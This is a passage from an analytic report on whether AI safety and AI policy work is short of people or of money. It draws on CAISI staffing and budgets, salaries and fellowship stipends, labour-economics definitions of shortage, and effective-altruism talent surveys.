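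Governments are a partial exception because their budgets, job notices and hearings are public. Most of the evidence is American, though, and much of it concerns one small agency.

### What policy employers say they lack

In interviews with MATS, policy employers most wanted people who know policy well and have direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They could learn some of this from books, but interviewees thought that political timing, how to build relationships across party lines and how a bureaucracy works can be learned only on the job.

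Żurek cites unpublished data that also suggest a strong need for people with both technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators (people who know how to get a proposal through a legislature or an agency).

*Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes a similar gap inside the US government. IAPS interviewed current and former officials and outside experts about the people the government would need in an AI emergency. Interviewees said that very few people have world-class expertise in both AI and a second relevant field, such as biosecurity. The government has many cybersecurity specialists, but one interviewee said it acutely lacks people who can manage projects involving both cybersecurity and AI.

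Employers' needs may have changed since 2023, when Sam Clarke surveyed teams that hire for AI governance. According to Żurek's summary, nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies all wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, and some company teams also wanted people to help put policies into practice. By 2026 the emphasis had moved away from research, at least at GovAI. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the most sought-after roles include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal directly with policymakers.

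The change may be smaller than it looks, because Clarke and GovAI were answering different questions. But it would make sense, because carrying out a policy takes more managers and negotiators than devising one. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on advanced AI, and GovAI expected much of its risk management work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with them.

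#### Roles in demand and roles that stay empty

An employer that needs many people can still succeed in hiring them. GovAI calls the demand for people outside research "urgent", yet it names eleven operations staff hired around 2025, as well as a new director of operations. It also names eleven new research scholars from the same period. According to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), IAPS hired ten people in research, policy and operations that year. Neither organisation reports how long its searches took or how many posts it failed to fill.

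GovAI and IAPS are well known and each receives thousands of fellowship applications, so they probably find hiring easier than most. A small advocacy group that needs an experienced lobbyist may find it much harder, especially if it is short of money. For now, GovAI's list is better evidence of which jobs are becoming more common than of which go unfilled.

#### Whether experience can be taught, and how much it matters

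MATS reports that employers wanted training programmes to place people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and thought these placements far more useful than a policy project done in isolation. The Horizon fellowship already does this in Washington. GovAI lends some of its staff to Britain's science and technology department and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that develops common policy standards.

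These placements can give a researcher a year or two of experience, but not the experience of someone who has spent fifteen years in Congress. Organisations that want political operators therefore have to recruit people who already have careers in politics.

A grantmaker who funds AI governance told Żurek that advocates learn less from their work than people assume, because the results take years to appear and are hard to trace to any one action. Even experienced advocates often disagree about which of their efforts helped. Żurek adds that this grantmaker entered grantmaking early in their career, which may have influenced their view.

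The argument is a good reason to doubt a veteran's opinion about which policies reduce catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to doubt that veterans are useful, since much of what they offer is practical knowledge. Someone who has worked for a committee knows who drafts the bill, when the text can still change and whom to call, and can learn all of that without finding out whether the law did any good.

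### A market divided into small pools

A researcher who studies AI models can do much the same work in Berkeley or London, but policy jobs are harder to move between. Żurek points out that people working on American policy usually have to live in Washington, or at least spend a lot of time there, while those working on EU policy mostly need to be in Brussels, where the European Commission has its AI Office. British policy work centres on London, where GovAI moved its main office from Oxford in 2025, partly to be closer to the people it advises.

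A job market divided by location can have a shortage in one city and a surplus in another, even if the total number of candidates matches the total number of jobs. Suppose Washington has 30 openings and Brussels has 10, and 20 qualified people live in each city. If nobody can move, Washington will have 10 empty posts and Brussels will have 10 people without work.

Citizenship requirements divide the job market further. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, employs only US citizens. They have to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, published by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Building AI surge capacity* notes that most people with doctoral-level AI skills in the United States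 were born abroad and concludes that much of this group cannot help in a classified emergency. Those who have become US citizens can help, so the loss is smaller than the share born abroad, but still large.

IAPS found that even citizens typically wait several months for a Secret-level security clearance, and that Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying, which IAPS thinks particularly affects recruitment from Silicon Valley. Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle for people at AI companies, who often hold shares or options they might have to sell before taking a government job.

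Some government posts also require a particular qualification, such as a law or policy degree. Political background matters mainly for senior and appointed posts. A Republican office is unlikely to hire someone who has spent ten years working for Democrats, and after an election, demand may shift to people whom nobody was hiring a year earlier. A candidate's previous employer can also affect their chances, as happened in CAISI's 2026 search for a director.

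Policy jobs require a security clearance, residence in a particular capital or an acceptable political history much more often than technical jobs do. Technical jobs also have barriers, including visas and, at some employers, security checks. GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025, but that total doesn't measure how many applicants could take a classified job in Washington.

### Government staff and budgets

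The US government had plenty of applicants when it last tried to hire AI specialists in large numbers. CIO Dive reported that applications for AI jobs through federal technology programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI and AI-related jobs, and they planned to hire over 500 more by the end of 2025. Many of these hires were probably meant to help agencies use AI, and few can have worked on catastrophic risk.

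The expansion did not last. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, but some later resigned or accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, according to *Building AI surge capacity*. The administration also froze federal hiring in 2025, with exemptions for national security and public safety. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that during the government shutdown that October, the administration dismissed employees at NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals.

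CAISI is the federal body whose work is closest to AI safety. IAPS put CAISI's staff at slightly over 20 in November 2025. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had more than three times as many staff in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

| Body or programme | Date | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI hiring drive | October 2023 to March 2024 | Over 150 hired, with over 500 more planned by the end of 2025 |
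| Homeland Security AI Corps | 2024 | About 50 hired, a number of whom later left |
| CAISI | November 2025 | Slightly over 20 staff |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | More than three times CAISI's staff |
| CAISI, by then CAISSI | 30 September 2026 | None of its six teams hiring |

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

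This difference also explains why estimates of the gap with Britain vary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both imply a similar British budget, about $80 million (eight times $10 million) or just under $90 million (six times $15 million).

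GovAI offers another comparison. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, more than Congress gave CAISI, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. About 60% of GovAI's spending went on staff and fellows. If CAISI spent the same share of its $10 million, it would have $6 million for staff. At $250,000 a head, about the top of the federal pay scale according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, that would pay for 24 people:

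> $10,000,000 × 0.60 ÷ $250,000 = 24

CAISI may spend its money quite differently, since testing AI models takes a lot of computing power, and many of its staff will cost less than that. Still, its actual staff size is close to what its regular budget would support on these assumptions. The loan would raise the supported number to 36, but a two-year loan is a poor basis for permanent posts.

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop. He proposed that amount in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which capped the bill at $20 million.

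### Three reasons for an empty government post

A government post may be empty because the agency has no money or permission to fill it, because hiring is slow, or because nobody suitable applies. Only the last is a shortage of suitable people, but from outside all three look like an agency with too few staff.

#### No money or permission

On 30 September 2026, NIST listed all six of CAISI's teams as not hiring, including those that test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. A count of job advertisements that day would have shown no demand for staff at CAISI, even though the White House's science adviser had called its funding inadequate two months earlier.

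The British institute is decent evidence that money limits hiring here more than a lack of people does. It has built a much larger staff despite recruiting from a much smaller technology industry and competing with some of the same AI companies. But it also works under different rules and has more influence within its government, which may make it a more attractive employer.

#### Slow hiring

Slow hiring leaves posts empty even when every search succeeds. An agency that fills 24 posts a year and takes six months to fill each one will have 12 empty posts on an average day. If it filled the same 24 posts in six weeks each, it would have about three.

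Hiring someone into the US government can realistically take six months. IAPS found that even the faster routes regularly take three to six months, and each has a drawback. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under one law, but not from AI companies. They can appoint outside experts as consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, a more flexible type of appointment, doesn't let agencies share the cost of a salary with the person's usual employer.

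*Building AI surge capacity* is mainly about bringing in outsiders for a few weeks or months during an emergency, so it judges these routes by a demanding standard. A four-month wait would be disastrous in a crisis but fairly ordinary for a permanent job. An agency can still lose its best candidates during that wait, since they are likely to have other offers, so slow hiring can lead to a shortage of suitable applicants.

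IAPS reports that hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge specialists quickly, and that government hiring tends to favour traditional credentials that many good candidates lack. An agency may therefore overlook suitable applicants and conclude that there were none.

#### No suitable applicant

There is some evidence of a real shortage of people. Officials told IAPS that experts in both AI and biology are rare. That combination of skills takes years to acquire, so faster hiring would not create more of these experts. Several interviewees also mentioned trouble recruiting and keeping AI staff in general, although one thought the national laboratories were less short of people than other agencies.

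An official reference to a shortage of candidates may not mean that few people applied, however. In a job notice for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which measures what new AI models can do, NIST referred to "a severe shortage of candidates". The phrase applies to whole occupations at NIST, not to the number of applicants for this job. It is a legal ground for direct hiring, which lets the agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. NIST would have had good reason to use direct hiring even with a long list of able candidates, because it is quicker.

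The requirements in the notice were fairly modest. Applicants for the less senior grade did not need a degree, only a year of specialised experience, at a level set by the civil service, in areas such as AI research or software. The terms may have put off more people than the requirements. A new employee might have to serve a trial year, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. The appointment could then last up to four years without a new competition.

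Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting people into government is hard, and that recruiting experts in testing AI is harder still because they could easily earn more at a company. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty" and said this would take resources. If more money would bring those people in, CAISI is as short of funding as it is of candidates. But it has recruited some very strong researchers on its present terms, including Paul Christiano, who previously led language model alignment at OpenAI.

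### CAISI's missing director

CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. One could reasonably infer from the vacancy alone that very few people are qualified to lead such an agency and that they have better offers. That would fit what Kratsios told Congress and suggest that the field should train more people who understand both AI and government.

The history of the post suggests a different explanation. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accepted. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department changed its mind while he was still completing his new-employee paperwork and appointed Chris Fall instead. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. Either way, a highly regarded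 candidate was willing to do the job, and the government decided against him.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, 16 weeks later, ABC News reported.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, blames the government for the vacancy. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) called the delay in naming a director "dangerous" and asked why the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. He has a political interest in blaming the administration, and the evidence that it forced out Fall is weaker than the evidence that it removed Burns, because the Commerce Department described Fall's departure as a resignation. But the evidence supports his main point, because in April the government had two people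 willing to lead the centre within a few days of each other, so the post can't have been empty then for lack of candidates.

That doesn't settle why the post stayed empty in the autumn. The next candidate has to consider that one predecessor lasted four days and another three months, and that the centre's independence is in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. If good candidates now refuse the job for these reasons, CAISI does have a shortage of applicants, but the government created it, and training more people would do little to fix it.

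## What salaries and stipends say about scarcity

Experts in testing AI models can earn more at a company than in government, as Kratsios told Congress, so pay may explain some of the empty posts. Economists test for a shortage by checking whether employers are bidding up pay. This test gives some useful evidence about technical alignment research but very little about AI policy.

### How economists test for a shortage

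*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting gap between the number of workers employers want and the smaller number willing to work at the going wage and conditions. By this definition, an employer's failure to fill a job at half the usual salary does not show a shortage.

In the 1950s many Americans thought the country was short of engineers, partly because companies were advertising for so many. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Advertisements for Engineers*, measured the display advertisements in Sunday issues of the *New York Times*. Their total area grew from 31 square inches in spring 1950 to 2,248 in autumn 1955. Defence contractors bought 86% of the 1955 space, and the government reimbursed their recruitment costs.

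Engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to those of doctors, dentists and lawyers, according to a summary of the two economists' findings in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. Their relative pay fell even between 1946 and 1950, when classified advertisements for engineers rose from 18 to 31 an issue.

In *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, Veneri (1999) explains why Blank and Stigler looked at relative pay. They thought a shortage most naturally meant that the supply of workers grows more slowly than demand at recent salaries. Salaries then rise, and employers give some of the work to less-trained, lower-paid workers.

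In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), Arrow and Capron argued that a shortage in the same market could last for years. A company needs time to notice that it can't hire at its current salary and to agree on a higher one, and workers need time to hear about the offer and move. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay rises steadily and never catches up. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage and, according to Köllő, Nagy and Tóth in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, blamed it mainly on the very rapid growth in demand. Blank and Stigler's data ran from 1929 to 1954, so the two studies cover partly different years.

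The mathematics is in Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*. Arrow assumed that pay rises in proportion to the number of vacancies. For a single occupation, the model settles at:

> lasting vacancies = yearly growth in demand ÷ (yearly pay rise per vacancy × vacancies closed per dollar of extra pay)

Suppose employers want 40 more researchers every year, a $10,000 rise in pay closes ten vacancies, and employers raise pay by $500 a year for each vacancy. Vacancies will climb towards 80. At 80 vacancies, pay rises by $40,000 a year, which closes 40 vacancies while 40 new ones open. If employers instead raised pay by $1,000 a year for each vacancy, vacancies would level off at 40, but pay would still rise by $40,000 a year.

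A dynamic shortage therefore produces both vacancies and rising pay. When there are vacancies but pay stays flat, the cause is something else, often that the employer pays too little. Köllő and colleagues cite a study of Russian industry in which the firms that complained of a shortage paid less than average and didn't raise wages in response.

The test can also indicate a shortage where none exists. Veneri looked for American occupations in which employment and pay had both grown much faster than average from 1992 to 1997 while unemployment stayed low. Seven of 68 qualified, and she found no reports of a shortage for six of them. The seventh was special education teachers. Their pay had risen 24%, compared with 13% for all workers, and their employers were struggling to hire.

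Barnow and colleagues warn that the test fails where the market doesn't set pay, as in many health care jobs. They also expect employers short of staff to try other remedies, such as advertising more widely, training people or lowering their requirements. AI safety employers have promoted juniors into management, but many still require managers to know the field before they are hired. Keeping that requirement doesn't rule out a shortage, since American pharmacists raised their entry requirement to a doctorate despite a persistently tight market.

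### Advertised salaries

Some technical nonprofits pay almost as much as AI companies, and others pay about half. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting lists $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco, plus equity. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, says on its *Careers* page that its salaries are "competitive with top AI labs". A job board's copy of its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* posting lists $286,000 to $503,000.

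METR and FAR.AI are both technical nonprofits in Berkeley, but FAR.AI offers a *Senior Research Engineer* $150,000 to $250,000. The midpoint of that range is $200,000, compared with about $395,000 at METR. This difference in pay doesn't show that METR's research is twice as neglected as FAR.AI's.

Policy salaries are lower, though the figures are less direct. Horizon pays its fellows $113,000 a year while they work in government offices and think tanks, according to a job board's AI-written summary of Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. GovAI's accounts allow a rough estimate for think-tank staff. About $7.1 million of its 2025 spending went on staff and fellows. If its 81 seasonal fellows cost $21,000 each, that leaves $5.4 million for an average of about 35 staff:

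> $5,400,000 ÷ 35 ≈ $155,000 each

This should include payroll taxes and benefits, so the average salary is probably lower. Many of GovAI's staff also work in London, where salaries in most professions are lower than in Washington. (AI companies are an exception. A copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) gives £250,000 to £270,000.)

| Employer | Post or measure | Yearly amount |
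|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity |
| METR | Research staff, Berkeley | $286,000–$503,000 |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 |
| US government | Top of the federal pay scale | about $250,000 |
| GovAI | Estimated average cost of a staff member | about $155,000 |
| Horizon | Fellow placed in a government office or think tank | $113,000 |

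The jobs require different amounts of experience, so the table can't give an exact premium for technical work, but the pay gap is too large for experience alone to explain. METR's lowest advertised salary is more than the US government pays almost anyone on its ordinary scale.

### Fellowship stipends

Among fellowships, pay depends much more on who runs the programme than on whether the research is technical. An earlier call for Anthropic's safety research fellowship offered $3,850 a week, though applicants are now referred to the job description for the current amount. Anthropic (2026) advertised $15,400 a month for its economics and policy fellows. This is exactly four times the weekly safety stipend, so the company appears to have paid technical and policy fellows the same.

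GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers $21,000 for three months, less than half Anthropic's rate for policy research. IAPS will pay $18,000 for three months in spring 2027, or $24,000 to senior fellows, with another $3,000 for those based in Washington or London.

| Fellowship | Stipend per month | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety research (earlier call) | about $16,700 | Money for computing |
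| Anthropic, economics and policy, 2026 | $15,400 | |
| Horizon, 2026 | about $9,400 | Health and training allowances |
| Horizon, junior fellows, 2026 | $6,250 | Health and training allowances |
| IAPS, senior fellows, spring 2027 | $8,000, or $9,000 in Washington or London | Travel and lodging for an opening fortnight |
| IAPS, fellows, spring 2027 | $6,000, or $7,000 in Washington or London | Travel and lodging for an opening fortnight |
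| GovAI, Washington, summer 2026 | $7,000 | Travel and weekday lunches |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 | Housing, meals and travel |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | Housing, meals and travel |

MATS also pays technical and policy fellows the same stipend. Technical fellows get a larger computing budget, up to $16,000 a month compared with $8,000 for the others, but they can't spend it on living expenses. MATS, which is mainly technical, pays slightly less in cash than GovAI does in Washington. But MATS covers housing and meals, so a fellow who would otherwise spend more than $600 a month on them is better off there.

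Stipends are a poor guide to scarcity because part of a fellowship's reward comes later. More than a third of Anthropic's past safety fellows joined the company full-time, and its advertised salaries for alignment researchers start at $350,000. Someone with a decent chance of such a job might accept a fellowship that paid nothing.

### Why technical posts pay more than policy posts

Technical salaries in alignment research mostly follow what AI companies will pay for the same skills in product work. The job board Fast AI Jobs gives a median salary of $300,000 for 89 research engineering posts, on the page where it reproduces Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). If companies doubled the pay of engineers who build commercial models, METR would have to raise its own salaries or lose staff, even though alignment research had become no more neglected.

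Policy salaries tend to follow think-tank budgets and civil-service scales, so they may not rise when candidates are scarce. Veneri describes the same problem in American schools, many of which must pay every teacher on one scale whatever the subject. These schools can't match what private employers offer people with mathematics degrees, so a shortage of mathematics teachers can persist without raising their pay. A government agency that needs people to test AI models is in much the same position.

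Pay is therefore likely to overstate scarcity in alignment research and understate it in AI policy. Technical pay can rise when the need for alignment research hasn't changed, and policy pay can stay flat while agencies are severely short of specialists.

Nonprofit budgets distort the comparison further. A company's salaries partly reflect what the work brings in from customers, but a think tank has no such income. Its salaries may be low because its donors care little about policy work, or because donors who care a great deal have seen that good candidates accept $120,000.

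Many candidates accept less for work they believe in, so a field that attracts committed people can fill its posts at low salaries even when most of the useful work remains undone. Some employers may even prefer modest salaries, because giving up income is a sign of commitment that is hard to fake. But low pay also keeps out committed people with children or debts. Low pay becomes harder to sustain as a field grows, because those willing to make the largest sacrifice probably join early and later recruits need more money.

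The pay gap does matter to donors, simply because technical researchers cost more. On the figures above, a donor could employ at least two GovAI staff for the price of one METR researcher. Policy would be the better use of the money unless the METR researcher was more than twice as useful as a GovAI staff member, and salary data don't show whether that is the case.

### One researcher with two offers

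Suppose a nonprofit offers $150,000 for a research post, and the person it wants has an offer of $450,000 from an AI company. She would give up two thirds of her potential salary by choosing the nonprofit. A few people would do that, but most wouldn't. If she declines, the nonprofit may report in the next survey that it can't find anyone suitable, even though it found a suitable candidate who turned it down.

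Suppose 20 people could do the job well. At the nonprofit's current salary of $150,000, only two would take it, and both already work at similar nonprofits. Six would take it at $250,000, twelve at $350,000, and all 20 at $450,000. The nonprofit has nobody left to hire at its current salary, but paying $100,000 more would give it four candidates, with no change in the number of capable people.

The nonprofit could equally be described as short of money. If the researcher took the company job and donated $300,000 a year to the nonprofit, then, ignoring tax, the nonprofit could offer $450,000 and hire somebody just as good. It lacks either a person who will work for $150,000 or another $300,000 a year, so whether to call it talent-constrained or funding-constrained is mostly a matter of wording.

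In practice the extra $300,000 may not be enough, since existing staff may need the same rise, as in 80,000 Hours' example. With nine researchers already on $150,000, filling the tenth post would cost:

> $450,000 + 9 × $300,000 = $3,150,000 a year

The vacancy also depends on how much the work is worth to the donors paying for it. If they value the post at $250,000 a year and the only available candidates want $450,000, they are right to leave it empty, because one more researcher there would be worth less than she costs. An outsider might infer nearly the opposite from the vacancy. If the donors value the post at $1 million but offer no more than $150,000, they may not have the money, or they may be worried about fairness to existing staff or about attracting people who only want the money.

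Veneri quotes a 1960s definition, from a study by Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel, that counts only posts with "budgeted funds" as part of a shortage. The nonprofit's post would qualify, but the definition leaves out useful work that nobody has agreed to fund, as does a count of vacancies.

When she declines, the effect on the field depends on the company job. Alignment research loses a potential researcher if she goes to build commercial products, but not if she joins Anthropic's alignment team. Even then, the field may lose some independence, since a nonprofit can publish findings that an AI company would rather not.

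When a nonprofit that offers a third of the market rate can't fill a post, low pay is the first explanation to check. Vacancies at employers that pay the market rate are better evidence that suitable people are rare, and METR is the clearest case. According to a copy of one of its research postings, it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers far more than the advertised range, so if it still can't fill a post, low pay is an unlikely explanation.

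### Rises, refusals and what applicants do next

Changes in pay for the same role are more informative than the difference between two roles, because the work and the skills stay roughly constant. Copies of three technical postings allow a rough comparison:

| Role | Earlier range | Later range | Change in the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR research staff | $250,000–$450,000 (March 2026) | $286,000–$503,000 (June 2026) | +13% |
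| FAR.AI research engineer | $80,000–$175,000 (December 2025) | $100,000–$190,000 (June 2026) | +14% |
| Anthropic alignment researcher | $280,000–$625,000 (March 2025) | $350,000–$500,000 (March 2026) | −6% |

The METR figures come from the posting above and a later copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff*. FAR.AI's earlier figure comes from an old listing for a research engineer, and the later one from its *Research Engineer* posting. Anthropic's earlier range comes from a copy of its *Research Engineer / Scientist* posting. The dates show only when each copy was online. Job boards can leave old advertisements up for months, so the two nonprofits may have taken longer to raise their pay than the table suggests.

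METR's increase is easier to trust over a longer period. In May 2024 it advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers, and the midpoint of that range has risen by about 31% in two years. The bottom rose much more than the top (59% against 20%), which suggests that METR now expects to pay even its less senior researchers close to a company salary.

These rises could reflect a dynamic shortage of technical researchers, but they could equally reflect nonprofits catching up with companies after years of paying less. The small fall at Anthropic is weak evidence either way, because the posted range leaves out equity, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company. Comparing the pay of safety researchers and product engineers at the same company would help most. If both groups' pay rose by 13%, the shortage would be of good machine learning engineers in general, and alignment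 teams would be competing for them like everyone else.

Records of refused offers would help to distinguish a shortage of people from a shortage of money. If an employer makes five offers and loses all five candidates to better-paid jobs, its pay is too low to compete. An employer that interviews 50 people and wants none of them lacks suitable candidates, and a higher salary may or may not attract them. The records would be more useful if they included the salary of the job each candidate took instead and whether that job was also in AI safety.

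At least 108 of the 126 people offered places in the MATS fellowship for summer 2026 accepted (86%), and some of the others may still have been deciding, so few people were turning MATS down over money. MATS also had about 17 applicants for every offer that summer, so it did not need more applicants. Yet it raised its monthly stipend by 28% between autumn 2026 and winter 2027. It may have wanted to stop its best applicants from choosing Anthropic's fellowship, or it may have thought that $5,000 a month was too little.

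The rise also lets MATS test whether better pay brings in more of the people it wants. MATS runs for ten weeks in autumn and twelve in winter, so a fellow's total stipend goes up by 54%, from about $11,500 to $17,700. Total applications will be a poor measure of the effect, since a larger stipend attracts weak applicants as well as strong ones. MATS could instead count how many applicants its mentors want to take on, and how many of those accept. If these numbers hardly increase, the people MATS wants are scarce in the short run, and raising the stipend won't be enough to find more of them. If they increase by dozens, low pay caused some of the apparent shortage. The change in length and season will make the result harder to interpret, so the cleanest comparison would be with a later winter round that differed only in the stipend.

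## What funders and grantees say about money and people

Salaries can't show whether an employer is short of people or money, and funders and the groups they support have argued about this for more than ten years. Career advisers and funders mostly said people were scarcer than money. The largest funder now says it is short of grantmakers, the staff who find, judge and recommend grants, while some advocacy groups say they lack money.

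### Talent gaps in 2015

80,000 Hours used AI safety as an example in its 2015 case for talent gaps. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had recently won large academic grants but might not find enough good researchers to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research. Open Philanthropy, through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna do most of their giving, added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours thought higher salaries would achieve little, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested in the work.

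80,000 Hours also expected the imbalance between funding and suitable people to grow. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion, but was granting only tens of millions of dollars a year. At a 5% return, spending the whole sum over 40 years would take about $600 million a year ($400 million in returns and $200 million of capital). 80,000 Hours knew of nothing that would increase the number of suitable people nearly as fast.

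Some funders also held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety and wanted to see some before giving. To outsiders, money withheld for this reason can look like money left unspent for lack of people to fund.

### The price of a recent hire

80,000 Hours then tried to measure the shortage by surveying leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's funding. It published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The main question was how much money an organisation would need that day to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, assuming the hire would not work for anyone else during that time.

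| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Median price of a senior hire | $1,000,000 (24 answers) | $3,000,000 (27 answers) |
| 10th to 90th percentile, senior | $500,000–$19,000,000 | $380,000–$20,000,000 |
| Median price of a junior hire | $250,000 (23 answers) | $450,000 (26 answers) |
| 10th to 90th percentile, junior | $30,000–$1,000,000 | $60,000–$3,210,000 |
| Average rating of talent constraint (0 to 4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
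| Average rating of funding constraint (0 to 4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The medians may have risen partly because the wording of the question changed. The 2017 question was about a person who had not been available to hire for another three years, and the 2018 question was about an employee who had to stop work. Losing a trained employee usually sets an organization back more than being unable to hire that person in the first place.

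The surveys are also only loosely about AI safety. The 37 participants in 2018 included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind, AI Impacts and two research groups in Berkeley. Four came from Open Philanthropy and three from 80,000 Hours itself.

#### Why the prices were so high

In 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), the explanations include plain error, since most people seem to have answered within a couple of minutes. Another is that some organisations could raise money easily and had little use for more. That matters a great deal for reading the results, because the price depends on two things:

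> price of a hire = good the hire does ÷ good the organisation could do with one more dollar

Suppose a hire does $300,000 worth of good in three years. An organisation that would get a dollar's worth of good from each extra dollar would ask for $300,000 to give that person up. One that already has nearly all the money it can use, and would get only ten cents' worth of good from each extra dollar, would ask for $3 million. A high figure can therefore be better evidence of ample funding than of scarce talent.

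Small differences between candidates can also produce large differences in how much an employer would pay for them. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, every hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time each year. A hire who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. An employer could therefore value its latest recruit highly and still be right to reject a runner-up who would have produced two thirds as much value.

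This helps to explain why organisations that named such high prices were hiring slowly. Together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018). 80,000 Hours later advised job seekers and funders against relying on the prices. The *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* again asked leaders how valuable different hires were, but it also warned against giving the answers too much weight.

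#### More useful questions from the same surveys

In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much more good they would do over three years with twice the funding or twice the talent pool. The median answers were 28% for funding and 40% for talent. Talent still ranked higher, but by much less than the prices suggest, and leaders expected doubling either to help quite a lot.

The 2018 survey has a rare comparison of technical and policy work. Respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person who could get a particular kind of job. The median was $2.5 million for both a technical safety researcher and a senior security official in the US government working on AI, and $1.43 million for a researcher on AI strategy. These answers show no clear preference for technical work over government work, but they are slight evidence, because only 18 people answered and their figures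 for the official ran from under $500,000 to over $20 million.

80,000 Hours also asked which skills were most needed. Twenty-three people chose government and policy experts for the movement as a whole, but only seven chose them for their own organisation. For machine learning and technical AI skills, the figures were 19 and 11. Many leaders evidently thought the movement badly needed policy expertise but had no post for it at their own organisations, so counting vacancies there would not have revealed the need.

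### Strong applicants who got no offer

Many people who heard that the movement was short of talent applied for jobs and were turned away. The best-known account is *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), by a pseudonymous applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applicant tried for 20 positions in a year, dropped out of three and got no offer from the other 17, which included a job evaluating grants. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for one research programme at Oxford.

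The applicant knew several others with similar records who had also failed every time. But a commenter who applied to the same Oxford programme got in, so strong newcomers weren't always rejected. These accounts show that some employers could reject excellent students while reporting a severe shortage of talent, but they can't show how often good candidates failed, because they come only from people who chose to write about their searches.

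80,000 Hours replied, in effect, that jobs and suitable candidates were both scarce. The organisations it had surveyed opened perhaps 20 to 40 positions a year in total, and they accepted well under a tenth of applicants because very few people suited the jobs. It had already narrowed its claim from a shortage of talent in general to a shortage of specific skills.

Another response was that money and people were both available but had not been matched. The anonymous post *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could have put the rejected applicants to work if funders had had time to evaluate those organisations. One start-up had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which repeatedly postponed its decision and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

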